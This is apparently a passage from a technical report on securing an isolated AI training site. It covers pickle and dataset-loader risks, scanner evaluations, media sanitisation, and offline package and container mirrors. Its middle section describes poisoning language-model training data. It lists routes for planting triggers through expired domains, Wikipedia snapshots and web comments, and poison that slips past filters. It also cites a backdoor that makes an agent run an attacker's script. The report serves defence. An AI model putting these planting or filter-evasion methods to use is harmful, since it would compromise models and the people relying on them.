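Rewriting a JSON file in canonical form helps even when the file is already valid. Suppose a record contains two fields called "text", one harmless and one malicious. An inspection program may read the first while the training program reads the second. A canonical copy has only one "text" field, so both programs read the same words. However, rewriting can change large numeric identifiers, because some JSON parsers store every number in a format that is exact only up to about 9 × 10^15. These parsers turn 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, which could attach a record to the wrong source. Storing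 identifiers as text avoids this error.

The rebuilding program should not tidy the text. Collapsing repeated spaces, for example, would break Python code, which depends on indentation. The program should apply a photograph's stored rotation before discarding the metadata, or some pictures will end up sideways. Saving images in a lossless format such as PNG preserves their quality but can make the files several times larger. A team should rebuild a small sample first and compare record counts, field values and a few hundred images with the originals.

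Like the filters at the boundary, rebuilding a file leaves poisoned sentences intact and cannot clean executables, because any instruction it removed might be one the program needs.

### Files that run code when opened

Datasets and model files can be dangerous because some formats do more than store data. In July 2026, a crafted dataset exposed credentials at Hugging Face, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

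Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the most common example of a file format that can run code when loaded. Many PyTorch checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, use it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can call other Python functions, so whoever writes the file may be able to run code on the computer that loads it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* repeats the standard advice never to load pickles from untrusted sources.

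Pickle is still common. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3 per cent of them. Users downloaded the most popular one 7.2 million times a month. Qin and colleagues then tested three scanners that look for dangerous instructions without loading the file:

| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged |
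|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Hugging Face uses PickleScan on its own site. All 21 models in the test that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe were harmless. None of the scanners could process the test files for one known evasion technique, and ModelScan missed every example of another.

Other reports show that scanners miss malicious files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models that got past PickleScan. Trail of Bits says in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository and that Hugging Face's scanners did not detect it. Trail of Bits has an interest in this result because it makes Fickling. Fickling avoids misses largely by flagging almost everything.

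Qin and colleagues built a more precise scanner, DITTO, which detected all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and flagged only 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. They also designed the benchmark, so someone else should repeat the test. Even if the 92 models were a random sample of real attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

A restricted loader is stricter than a scanner because it refuses any instruction outside an approved list. PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default since version 2.6. Restricted loaders also reject some legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research loader, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

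The simplest policy is to keep pickle files out of the isolated environment and admit only data formats such as safetensors and GGUF. Staff who convert a pickle outside the environment should use a restricted loader and reject any model the loader blocks. They should check each file's contents, because its extension may not show that it contains a pickle. NumPy arrays can contain pickles, and Hugging Face also warns about Keras models, whose Lambda layers can contain arbitrary code.

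### Dataset loaders and scientific files

Until recently, a dataset on Hugging Face could include a Python script that downloaded and prepared the data, so loading the dataset meant running its publisher's code. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a maintainer explained that Hugging Face had disabled its online preview for these datasets because some people were abusing it.

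Version 4.0.0 of the datasets library, released on 9 July 2025, removed support for loading scripts, so older datasets that rely on them now fail with an error. In another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, the suggested solutions are to use a converted copy of the dataset or to go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. An isolated site should convert the dataset outside and import the resulting Parquet files, because downgrading would re-enable loading scripts. A weekly search for versions of the library below 4.0.0 will show whether anyone has downgraded.

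Datasets could still be unsafe after scripts were removed. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a flaw in versions of the datasets library up to 5.0.0. Crafted file names in a dataset's metadata could make the library read files elsewhere on the computer. The release list in Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026) shows that Hugging Face released version 5.0.1 four days after that entry appeared. A site should confirm that its version contains the fixes for this flaw and the extraction flaw described earlier.

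Opening a file in some scientific formats can also cause other files to be read, by design. HDF5 stores large arrays of measurements or images, and the datasets library can load it. Heber (2026), who directs the group that maintains HDF5, warns that an HDF5 file can refer to data in other files or require the reading software to load a plugin. He advises services to reject external storage unless they need it, and to run the reading software with access to as few files as possible. Inspection software should list references to other files without following them.

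A conversion machine can apply this advice by giving the reading program access to only one HDF5 file and an empty output folder, with no network connection or passwords. It can then write the arrays to a simpler format. NetCDF-4, a common format for climate data, is built on HDF5 and needs the same precautions. If a legitimate dataset spans several linked files, staff should combine them outside.

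### Matching inspection to the volume

A scanning node that reads 1 gigabyte per second takes 11.6 days to read one petabyte. If five malware engines and a CDR program each read the data once, inspection takes about 69 days on one node, or a week on ten. Running every check on all the data would therefore take much longer than sending it over a fast link.

The site can save most of this time by sorting imports into tiers according to risk:

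| Tier | Material | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple data | Text, tables and images | Rebuild every file; scan a random sample for malware |
| Complex data | PDFs, HDF5 files and pickle models | Scan with all engines, then convert to a simpler format |
| Code | Packages, containers, drivers and firmware | Scan with all engines, test in a sandbox, check signatures and origin |

Suppose the petabyte contains 990 terabytes of simple data and 10 terabytes of complex data. Rebuilding or converting all of it takes 11.6 node-days. Scanning only the complex data with five engines adds 0.6, for a total of 12.2 node-days, so ten nodes finish in a little over a day. Scanning a random 1 per cent of the simple data with one engine adds less than three hours on a single node. Skipping the full malware scan is reasonable for the simple data because the original files never enter the environment.

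These calculations should use the unpacked size, which for a recent raw web crawl raises the time for one pass from 26 hours to about 4.6 days. Images may also need more processor time than their size suggests. If decoding and rewriting one image takes 50 milliseconds on one processor core, a billion images take about nine days on a 64-core machine.

Sandbox time depends on the number of items. At five minutes each, 1,000 packages take about three and a half days in one sandbox, or just over four hours in 20. A million shards would take nine and a half years in one sandbox, so simple data should not go through a sandbox.

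A growing queue is a sign of too little inspection capacity. An unusually fast inspection is a warning sign too, because the software may have skipped files. Operators should compare the number of bytes each engine read with the number that arrived, and hold the delivery if the two differ.

### Fresh media and sanitisation

The manifest for the fresh drives must list the digests of the approved files after any rebuilding, not those of the originals. For small imports, write-once optical discs are a good alternative. A disc has no firmware, and nobody can change its contents once it has been written. A 100-gigabyte disc is large enough for malware signatures or a few containers, but 60 terabytes of text would need 600 discs.

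NIST's guide to portable media allows organisations to reformat a device and reuse it in another environment. Reformatting may leave recoverable data, so this advice does not suit drives that have been inside an isolated training site. When such a drive wears out, the site has to sanitise or destroy it.

The current American guidance on sanitising media is Revision 2 of SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 version on 26 September 2025. NIST's announcement of the revision, also titled *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, defines sanitisation as making access to the data on a medium infeasible for a given level of effort. Sanitisation is meant to keep old data secret, so a sanitised drive may still have malicious firmware.

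The NIST guidance recognises three methods of sanitising media, according to Jetico's vendor summary, *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained*. Clear usually means overwriting the data, which stops simple recovery tools. Purge is meant to prevent laboratory recovery as well, and Destroy also makes the medium unusable. Physical destruction on site is the safest choice for a failed drive that held model weights or secret research, because a broken drive may not carry out an erase command properly.

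If a drive holds only encrypted data, cryptographic erase makes the data unreadable in seconds by destroying every copy of the key. Overwriting a 30-terabyte drive takes about 33 hours, as long as filling it. Many drives encrypt data themselves, but the site then has to trust the drive's firmware to delete the key. Encrypting the files before writing them to the drive keeps the key under the site's control.

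## Screening training data for planted content

A text file that contains no malware can still harm a model trained on it. For example, an attacker could publish several hundred web pages in which nonsense always follows a particular odd phrase. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so training on these pages may teach it to produce nonsense whenever the phrase appears in its input.

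Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call the phrase that sets it off a trigger. A model with a backdoor behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor. Other poisoning needs no trigger, such as attempts to change a model's opinions or make it worse at everything. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker planted, usually measured in tokens.

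### How planted content gets into a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to plant content in training data. The first affects image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the images. When a web domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. In a local test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of its images, and the model they trained then misclassified a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

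The second route uses sites that publish regular snapshots, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. The snapshot keeps the change even if editors soon undo it. Without making any malicious edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles this way, although account bans and limits on editing would reduce that figure. They also looked for signs that someone had used expired domains to poison two image datasets, and found none.

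Website comments are a third route for planted content. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on pages from Common Crawl. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages. Text extraction kept 72 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, which automated software could do. Online adverts did not work because their text does not appear in the crawled pages.

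### How much poison an attack needs

The best-known estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs is 250. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which had some ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed.

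The number of planted documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. In a 60-terabyte text corpus, they would take up about 1.7 megabytes. But a corpus that size has nearly 60 times more tokens than the largest one in the experiment, so nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

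Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn. The researchers found that more training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an AI agent download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then also post-trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor's trigger was an ordinary-looking folder path that contained a company's name.

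At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1 per cent. Tests without the trigger showed no loss of ability. But a rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, though that run used a rare string as the trigger, which was already a weaker attack.

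This command would fail in an isolated environment because the agent could not reach the attacker's server. But a different backdoor could delete files inside the environment, and the same command could work later if the company deploys the model outside it.

Other experiments also suggest that 250 is not a universal threshold. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning in the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so the percentage mattered rather than the count. For general damage, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoning rate.

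The effect of model size is unclear too. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models kept less of it after post-training. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15 per cent in one with 709 million.

### Checks on where the data came from

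A source allowlist admits data only from named publishers. It makes planting text harder, but a strict list excludes most of the web. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent. A more practical list would name trusted sites within the crawl. Staff would have to remove comment sections from those sites, since ordinary text extraction keeps most comments. They should also drop any domain that has changed owner since they approved it.

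Digests are a strong defence against the expired-domain attack if the dataset's maintainer calculated them when making the list. The downloader rejects any image that no longer matches its digest. Six of the datasets in the 2023 study added digests after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, harmless resizing or recompression also changes an image's digest. In one set of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. A strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the available images. It would also have accepted any image that was already poisoned in 2018.

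Comparing snapshots from different dates can reveal short-lived edits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors undo 50 per cent of Wikipedia vandalism within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Training data is rarely urgent, so an isolated site could hold a snapshot for a few weeks and then remove any passages that editors have since deleted.

This works less well on the open web, where pages change constantly and nobody is responsible for undoing malicious edits. When Carlini and colleagues compared versions of LAION-400M about five months apart, 175 million images had changed. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. A training site that treated every change as suspicious would have far too many to investigate.

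### Checks on the content

Deduplication removes poison that an attacker has copied many times, but it misses poison with varied wording. In the comment experiment, removing duplicate documents did not change how much poison survived. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write their poison in 50 styles on 10,000 topics, which leaves few duplicates to find.

Having a model rewrite the corpus removes some other kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The rewriting model also needs careful vetting because it would affect every document.

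Anomaly filters and classifiers look for documents that differ from normal data. They can be excellent at finding crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested one filter that looks for unusual word frequencies and another that asks a language model to judge each example:

| Test data | Flagged by word frequencies | Flagged by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Poisoned examples with an obvious trigger word | 100% | 100% |
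| Poisoned examples from Phantom Transfer | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |

The Phantom Transfer examples came from a model instructed to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. Draganov and colleagues removed every visible reference to the target, leaving short, ordinary answers. Other models trained on those answers still came to favour the target. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked raised its detection rate to at most 5.8 per cent. None of the 11 defences they tested reliably stopped the attack.

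This result is a concern for anyone importing a ready-made fine-tuning dataset, but it is less relevant to web crawls. The main experiments used datasets that were entirely poisoned, and an attacker can rarely control that much of a crawl. For fine-tuning data, knowing who generated the examples, and with which model, matters more than running another filter.

Many detectors also need a set of trusted clean examples for comparison, which an attacker may poison too. *SAGE* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of five such defences, performance collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned. A site should therefore build its trusted set by hand from sources outside the crawl. It should still expect to miss some poisoned data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against poison that looks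 statistically normal.

### Training a small model to look for triggers

A developer can also train a small model on the corpus and test it for backdoors before starting the main run. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a 600-million-parameter model needs about 0.15 per cent as much as a 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

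The test model has to be trained on the whole corpus or a suspicious part of it. A random 1 per cent sample would contain only two or three of 250 poisoned documents, too few for the model to learn the backdoor. Even after full training, finding no backdoor is weak evidence that the data is clean, because small models may not learn what large ones do. In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, the smallest model showed the backdoor far less often than the largest.

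Finding an unknown trigger is difficult too. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 2.8 × 10^14 three-token triggers, and testing all of them at a million per second would take nearly nine years. Better search methods exist, but *BackFlush* (2026) notes that most detection methods still rely on repeated fine-tuning or exhaustive searches. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of four methods for drawing out backdoors, found that some poisoned models do unusually well or badly on tests of truthfulness. Unusual scores are a useful warning sign, but the poisoned agents in the experiment above showed no such change in ability.

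Small test models are most useful for checking specific suspicions. If a filter finds a strange phrase on 300 unrelated websites, staff can train a model on those pages and see how it responds to the phrase.

### The review burden

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. Reviewing those 10 million documents at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 person-years of 2,000 hours. At the word-frequency filter's false-positive rate of 3.6 per cent, it would take 3,000 person-years. Ten reviewers could finish in a year only if the rate were about 0.012 per cent or lower.

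If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the detector flags them all, a reviewer will find only one for every 40,000 flagged documents they read, or about one every four months.

A site can review a random sample of the flagged documents and discard the rest, because most training documents are replaceable. Reviewing a 1 per cent sample takes less than one person-year, and the sample has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. If the reviewer recognises it, staff can search the whole corpus for the same phrase. The main weakness is that a reviewer may not recognise a poisoned document, since a false statement in a believable technical note is harder to notice than gibberish.

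Discarding 0.1 per cent of a corpus does little harm unless the losses are concentrated. A detector may wrongly flag many documents on one subject, such as computer security, so staff should compare the share of documents flagged in each source before deleting anything.

Missed documents are a harder problem than false alarms. In the gibberish experiment, the attack worked with 250 planted documents but not with 100. To leave only 100, a filter would have to catch 60 per cent of 250 documents, 96 per cent of 2,500, or 99.6 per cent of 25,000. An attacker who can easily publish text can therefore overcome a fairly good filter by publishing more of it.

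### Screening anyway, and keeping the records

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires screening, even though they consider robust detection an unsolved problem. It calls for stricter thresholds for training data and infrastructure code, and for companies to invest in better detectors.

Filters catch careless attackers with little effort and force others to disguise their poison or publish much more of it. But disguise does not necessarily weaken an attack. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose was both harder to filter and far more effective than poison written as sample conversations. With the folder-path trigger and the largest agent, the prose worked on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 3.2 per cent for the conversations. A company therefore shouldn't assume a screened corpus is clean, and still needs to test the finished model and restrict what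 its agents can do. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands before they run more practical than trying to guarantee clean data.

Screening also becomes more useful over time. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. A company can use this advantage only if it keeps the data and good records of how it screened them.

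Each document's record should include an identifier, the digest, the detector's version and score, and the final decision. At 100 bytes per document, records for 10 billion documents take up 1 terabyte. Keeping the score as well as the decision lets staff apply a stricter threshold later without running the detector again. If researchers publish a newly discovered trigger, one machine reading 1 gigabyte per second can search 60 terabytes of text for it in about 17 hours.

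The company should keep at least one detector and its thresholds inside the isolated environment. Attackers can test their text against public filters before publishing it, and an intruder in the staging area could do the same with the company's private filters. Staff can also add harmless test documents with known triggers to each delivery and count how many the detectors find. A sudden drop suggests that a detector has stopped working or someone has changed its settings. Staff must remove the test documents before training.

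If a later scan finds poison, the index from documents to training runs shows which models were trained on it. The safest remedy is to return to a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned shard was used and train again without the poisoned data. This can waste weeks of computing, so it is worth rescanning the corpus with the newest detectors just before a large run.

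## Building offline package and container repositories

Researchers can usually wait weeks for training data to be scanned again, but they often want a new software library the same day. On an ordinary computer, one command downloads the library and everything it depends on from the internet. Inside an isolated environment, the same command has to find all those files on an internal server, so someone must work out in advance which files it will need.

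### What an install command does

Most Python users install software with pip, a program maintained by the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA). When a researcher types "pip install torch" to get PyTorch, pip reads the request, determines which other packages PyTorch needs, builds any that are not ready to use, and then installs them all, according to PyPA's *pip install*.

Pip finds those other packages through an index, a server that lists the files available for each package. It selects a file compatible with the computer, reads that file's requirements, and repeats the process for each required package until it has found them all.

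The files are either wheels, which are ready-made packages that pip only has to unpack, or source distributions, which have to be built first. Building a source distribution runs its publisher's code and may download more files. PyPA's *Secure installs* warns that pip does not check for remote tampering by default. It recommends accepting only wheels and checking every file against a digest stored locally.

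A machine-learning project usually draws on several outside sources:

| Source | What it supplies | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI, the main Python index | PyTorch, most Python libraries and many Nvidia libraries | Some packages have no wheel |
| PyTorch's own index | Builds for other CUDA versions | Each CUDA version has its own address |
| Conda channels | Python packages, compilers and system libraries | One package may need files from two folders |
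| Container registries, such as Docker Hub | Complete software environments | Signatures are separate objects |
| Operating-system repositories | Compilers, system libraries and drivers | Nvidia has its own repositories |
| Model hubs, such as Hugging Face | Weights, vocabularies and datasets | Some libraries also fetch compiled code |
| Code hosts, such as GitHub | Source code and some ready-made builds | Build scripts can download from here without pip's knowledge |

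A site that allows only PyPI through its staging firewall will soon find that some projects don't install, because they need packages hosted elsewhere. Even one vendor can have many addresses. Nvidia's *Installing cuDNN Backend on Linux* lists a separate repository for each combination of Linux version and processor type.

### Four repository designs

A full mirror copies an entire repository. PyPI holds 43.6 terabytes of files, and piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 736,344 packages in March. The files would fit on two 30-terabyte drives and take about ten hours to transfer over a 10-gigabit link.

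Inspection takes far longer. Testing just one release of every PyPI package for five minutes each in a sandbox would take seven years, or four months with 20 sandboxes. A site with a full mirror therefore has to admit most packages without testing them, including any malicious ones that PyPI has not yet removed.

Bandersnatch is the usual tool for a full PyPI mirror. velodex's *From bandersnatch*, which promotes a competing tool, recommends bandersnatch for sites that must keep every package offline by policy. It also says the mirror can lag PyPI by up to about an hour. The bandersnatch maintainers are looking for more help, so a site that depends on the tool should be ready to fix problems itself.

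A curated subset holds only packages that staff have approved. It would take up about 300 gigabytes with 3,000 packages, five versions of each and an average of 20 megabytes per version. Staff can use bandersnatch to select packages by name, platform or Python version, but some of its filters can exclude packages that machine learning needs. The example in bandersnatch's *Mirror filtering* blocks projects whose files total more than 1 gigabyte. That setting would exclude PyTorch (271.4 gigabytes), SciPy and NumPy unless staff made exceptions.

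Another filter keeps only the newest releases of each package. PyTorch requires one exact version of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines. Nvidia's *cuDNN runtime libraries* lists 17 versions released between August 2025 and May 2026, about one every 17 days. A mirror that kept the latest three would lose the required version after roughly seven weeks.

A per-project bundle contains the exact files one project needs. It is easy to inspect and makes experiments repeatable, but researchers need another import whenever they add a library. A pull-through proxy fetches each package from the internet when someone first requests it and keeps a copy.

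| Design | Storage | Wait for a new package | Attack surface | Friction for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mirror | 43.6 TB for PyPI alone | Hours | Anything on PyPI | Low |
| Curated subset | Hundreds of GB | Hours to days if it is not on the list | Approved packages | Moderate |
| Per-project bundle | About 3–10 GB each | Hours to days for every change | One project's files | High |
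| Pull-through proxy | Only what people request | Seconds | Anything on the index, plus an outbound path | Lowest |

A pull-through proxy that serves an isolated environment breaks the isolation, as the 2026 incident at OpenAI showed. In the staging area, however, staff can install a project through a proxy, then use the proxy's cache as a list of what to inspect and import. Tools such as velodex can also fill a cache on a connected network for someone to carry across an air gap.

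A curated package index inside the isolated environment is the best default for most sites. It can grow as projects need it, with each approved project adding packages that others can then use. Bundles suit unusual projects whose libraries no other project should use.

### The Python procedure

A lockfile lists the exact version and digest of every package in a project, including those the researcher never named. Python's standard format is pylock.toml. InfoQ (2026) reports that only one installer, uv, could use these files until pip 26.1 added experimental support. Lockfiles can be long. Willison (2026) locked two packages and got a 519-line file. Reviewers should therefore read only the changes since the last approved version.

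The import can then go as follows:

1. In the staging area, start a disposable computer or container with the same operating system, processor type and Python version as the machines inside.
2. Resolve the project's requirements there and write the lockfile. PyPA's *pip lock* guarantees the result only for the Python version and platform that produced it.
3. Have someone review new packages and unexpected version changes.
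4. Download the wheels and check each against its digest in the lockfile.
5. Build wheels for any packages that exist only as source, and add their digests.
6. Inspect the files, sign the manifest and send everything inside.
7. Publish the files on an internal index and install the project on a clean machine.

Staff can skip the matching computer in the first step. PyPA's *pip download* describes options for fetching wheels for a different platform and Python version. Staff should set all four options (platform, Python version, implementation and binary interface), because pip fills in any missing values from the machine it runs on. The options control which wheels pip accepts, but not necessarily how it reads conditional requirements. PyTorch requires most of its Nvidia libraries only on Linux, so a download run on a Mac may omit them. Running the download in a matching Linux container avoids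 this problem.

A waiting period is an easy extra precaution, because users and researchers often discover malicious releases within days. pip can ignore anything uploaded after a chosen date or within the last few days. When Willison asked for a version of his own package at least four days old, pip skipped the one he had released three days earlier. The filter works only if the package index supplies upload times. Staff also need a way to bypass the wait for an urgent security fix.

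Inside, the index can be as simple as a folder of wheels. A larger site may prefer devpi, a Python package server that supports private indexes, or Pulp, which manages several types of repository and keeps numbered versions of each. With a folder, a strict installation command looks like this:

```
python -m pip install --no-index --find-links=/srv/wheels \
    --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary=:all: -r locked.txt
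```

The `--no-index` and `--find-links` options make pip use only the internal folder. With `--require-hashes`, pip rejects any file whose digest does not match the list. `--no-deps` stops pip from adding unlisted packages, which is why *Use “pip install” safely* recommends it alongside digests. `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source distributions.

Debian's *repeatable-installs.md*, a copy of pip's manual, presents checking package digests as an alternative to running a private index that takes less work. An isolated site needs both, because its machines can't download packages from outside. Checking digests again at installation also protects researchers if someone tampers with the internal server after the import.

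Staff who build packages from source now have to limit tool versions with a separate build constraint. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) for pip 26.2 warns that ordinary constraints files no longer affect the isolated environments in which pip builds packages. If staff rely on an old constraints file, a build may fetch the newest compiler tools instead of the approved ones.

### The conda procedure

Conda installs Python packages as well as compilers and other software that isn't written in Python. It gets packages from channels. Each channel has one folder per platform and another, called noarch, for packages that don't depend on the platform. Each folder has an index file, repodata.json, that lists its packages and their requirements.

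To import a subset of conda packages, staff first resolve the environment outside the isolated network and save a lockfile that lists the exact package files and their digests. They download those files, keep them in their original folders, and build new index files that list only what they downloaded. If they copied the original index instead, conda could choose a package that is listed but missing.

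The imported channel should always include both the linux-64 and noarch folders. Copying only linux-64 is a common mistake. For example, Anaconda's listing of Nvidia's channel appears to place cuda-cudart_linux-64, a set of CUDA files for 64-bit Linux, under noarch despite its name.

Conda also chooses packages based on the machine's hardware. If the staging machine has no GPU, conda may select a CPU-only version of PyTorch. That version will install correctly inside the isolated environment, but training will not use the GPUs. Staff can prevent this by setting `CONDA_OVERRIDE_CUDA` to the CUDA version conda should assume, then checking the build names in the lockfile.

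### The container procedure

A container image consists of layers of files and a manifest that lists the digest of each layer. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "latest", which the publisher can move to another image at any time. PyTorch's instructions, for example, use the "latest" tag. Staff in the staging area should look up the digest of the tagged image, approve that digest and use it to copy the image.

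One tag may cover several processor types by pointing to an index with one manifest for each type. The copying tool skopeo normally copies only the image that matches the machine running it, so a site with both Intel-compatible and Arm servers should use skopeo's option to copy all the images. Copying the complete set also preserves the index's digest. If staff approved that digest but copied only one image, a request for the approved digest will fail inside the isolated environment.

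Signatures, parts lists and attestations (signed statements about an artifact, such as how it was built) are often separate objects that refer to the image's digest, so a tool can copy the image without them. Staff should list everything that refers to the digest, copy those objects too, and confirm that the internal registry can find them.

Several tools automate parts of this work. Harbor is a registry that can store images inside the isolated environment and scan them for vulnerabilities. Red Hat's oc-mirror copies the images for its OpenShift platform to disk, then loads them into a registry in the isolated environment. Zarf packs a Kubernetes application into one archive, including its images and configuration. This helps because Kubernetes applications often start small helper containers that people forget to import.

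Vendor containers can save staff from compiling a lot of software themselves. Nvidia's *vLLM Release 25.11* describes an image for running language models that includes compiled libraries such as FlashAttention, which speeds up a central calculation in these models. But the image's copy of PyTorch is version 2.10.0a0, an early release that pip ranks below 2.10.0. If a researcher adds a package that requires PyTorch 2.10 or later, pip may replace Nvidia's build with the ordinary one. Installing extra packages without their dependencies avoids this, but staff need to check those dependencies themselves first.

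### Importing PyTorch 2.15

PyTorch version 2.15 was released on 28 October (PyTorch, 2026). PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026) lists 28 wheels for different combinations of Python version, processor and operating system. Together they total about 9 gigabytes, but a cluster running Python 3.13 on Intel-compatible Linux servers needs only one of them, which is 539 megabytes.

That wheel has 14 direct requirements. One of them, cuda-toolkit, brings in ten more Nvidia components, and other packages add three small libraries. The total is about 28 packages, including PyTorch itself:

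| Part | Packages | Download size |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1 | 539 MB |
| cuDNN | 1 | About 500 MB |
| cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library | 1 | About 400 MB |
| Other GPU libraries and tools | 16 | Roughly 1.3 GB |
| General Python libraries | 9 | Roughly 15 MB |

The cuDNN and cuBLAS sizes come from nearby versions, and the last two rows are planning estimates. The whole set should be a little under 3 gigabytes, which would take less than half a minute to transfer over a 1-gigabit-per-second link.

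A practical training stack also needs libraries such as Transformers, Datasets, DeepSpeed and FlashAttention. With their dependencies, these might add 50 to 60 packages and half a gigabyte. If each package spends five minutes in a sandbox, 85 packages take about seven hours one at a time, or 25 minutes across 20 sandboxes.

The resolver, the part of pip that works out dependencies, will still miss several things.

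**Source-only packages.** DeepSpeed and FlashAttention have usually appeared on PyPI only as source distributions, so a wheels-only download will fail. That is better than building them unnoticed. To build FlashAttention, staff need the same versions of Python and PyTorch as the isolated environment, plus Nvidia's CUDA compiler, which is not among the ten components that PyTorch requires. FlashAttention's build script has tended to look for a ready-made wheel on GitHub first. Staff who want to build from source should turn that off, because otherwise the script may download a wheel instead of building one.

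DeepSpeed can delay compiling some of its parts until a program needs them, and PyTorch's own compiler may need a C compiler on the training machine. If the container has no compiler, installation succeeds but the first training job fails. To prevent this, staff can compile DeepSpeed's parts outside the isolated environment and include a C compiler in the container.

**Runtime downloads.** A script may rely on a library to download a model or tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) from Hugging Face when it runs. Some libraries also download code this way, such as compiled GPU routines. Staff should import these files separately and set the libraries to offline mode.

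One good test is to install the stack on a clean staging machine with the same type of GPU, disconnect the network and run a short training job. The job should load a tokeniser, use every optional feature the team needs, save a checkpoint and load it again. The machine must start with empty caches, since files left over from an earlier run could hide a missing download.

Older accelerators take more work to support. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) explains that version 2.15 has no prebuilt wheels for CUDA 12, so the published wheels no longer support Nvidia's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs. A site with Volta GPUs can stay on version 2.14 or build PyTorch from source, and should keep its old wheels either way.

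The team will need to repeat the import often. PyTorch 2.15 came eight weeks after version 2.14, although PyTorch's description still mentions three minor releases a year. The files are growing too. cuDNN's Linux wheel grew 40 per cent, from 358.8 megabytes in version 9.18 to 503.9 megabytes in version 9.25.

### Dependency confusion and index priority

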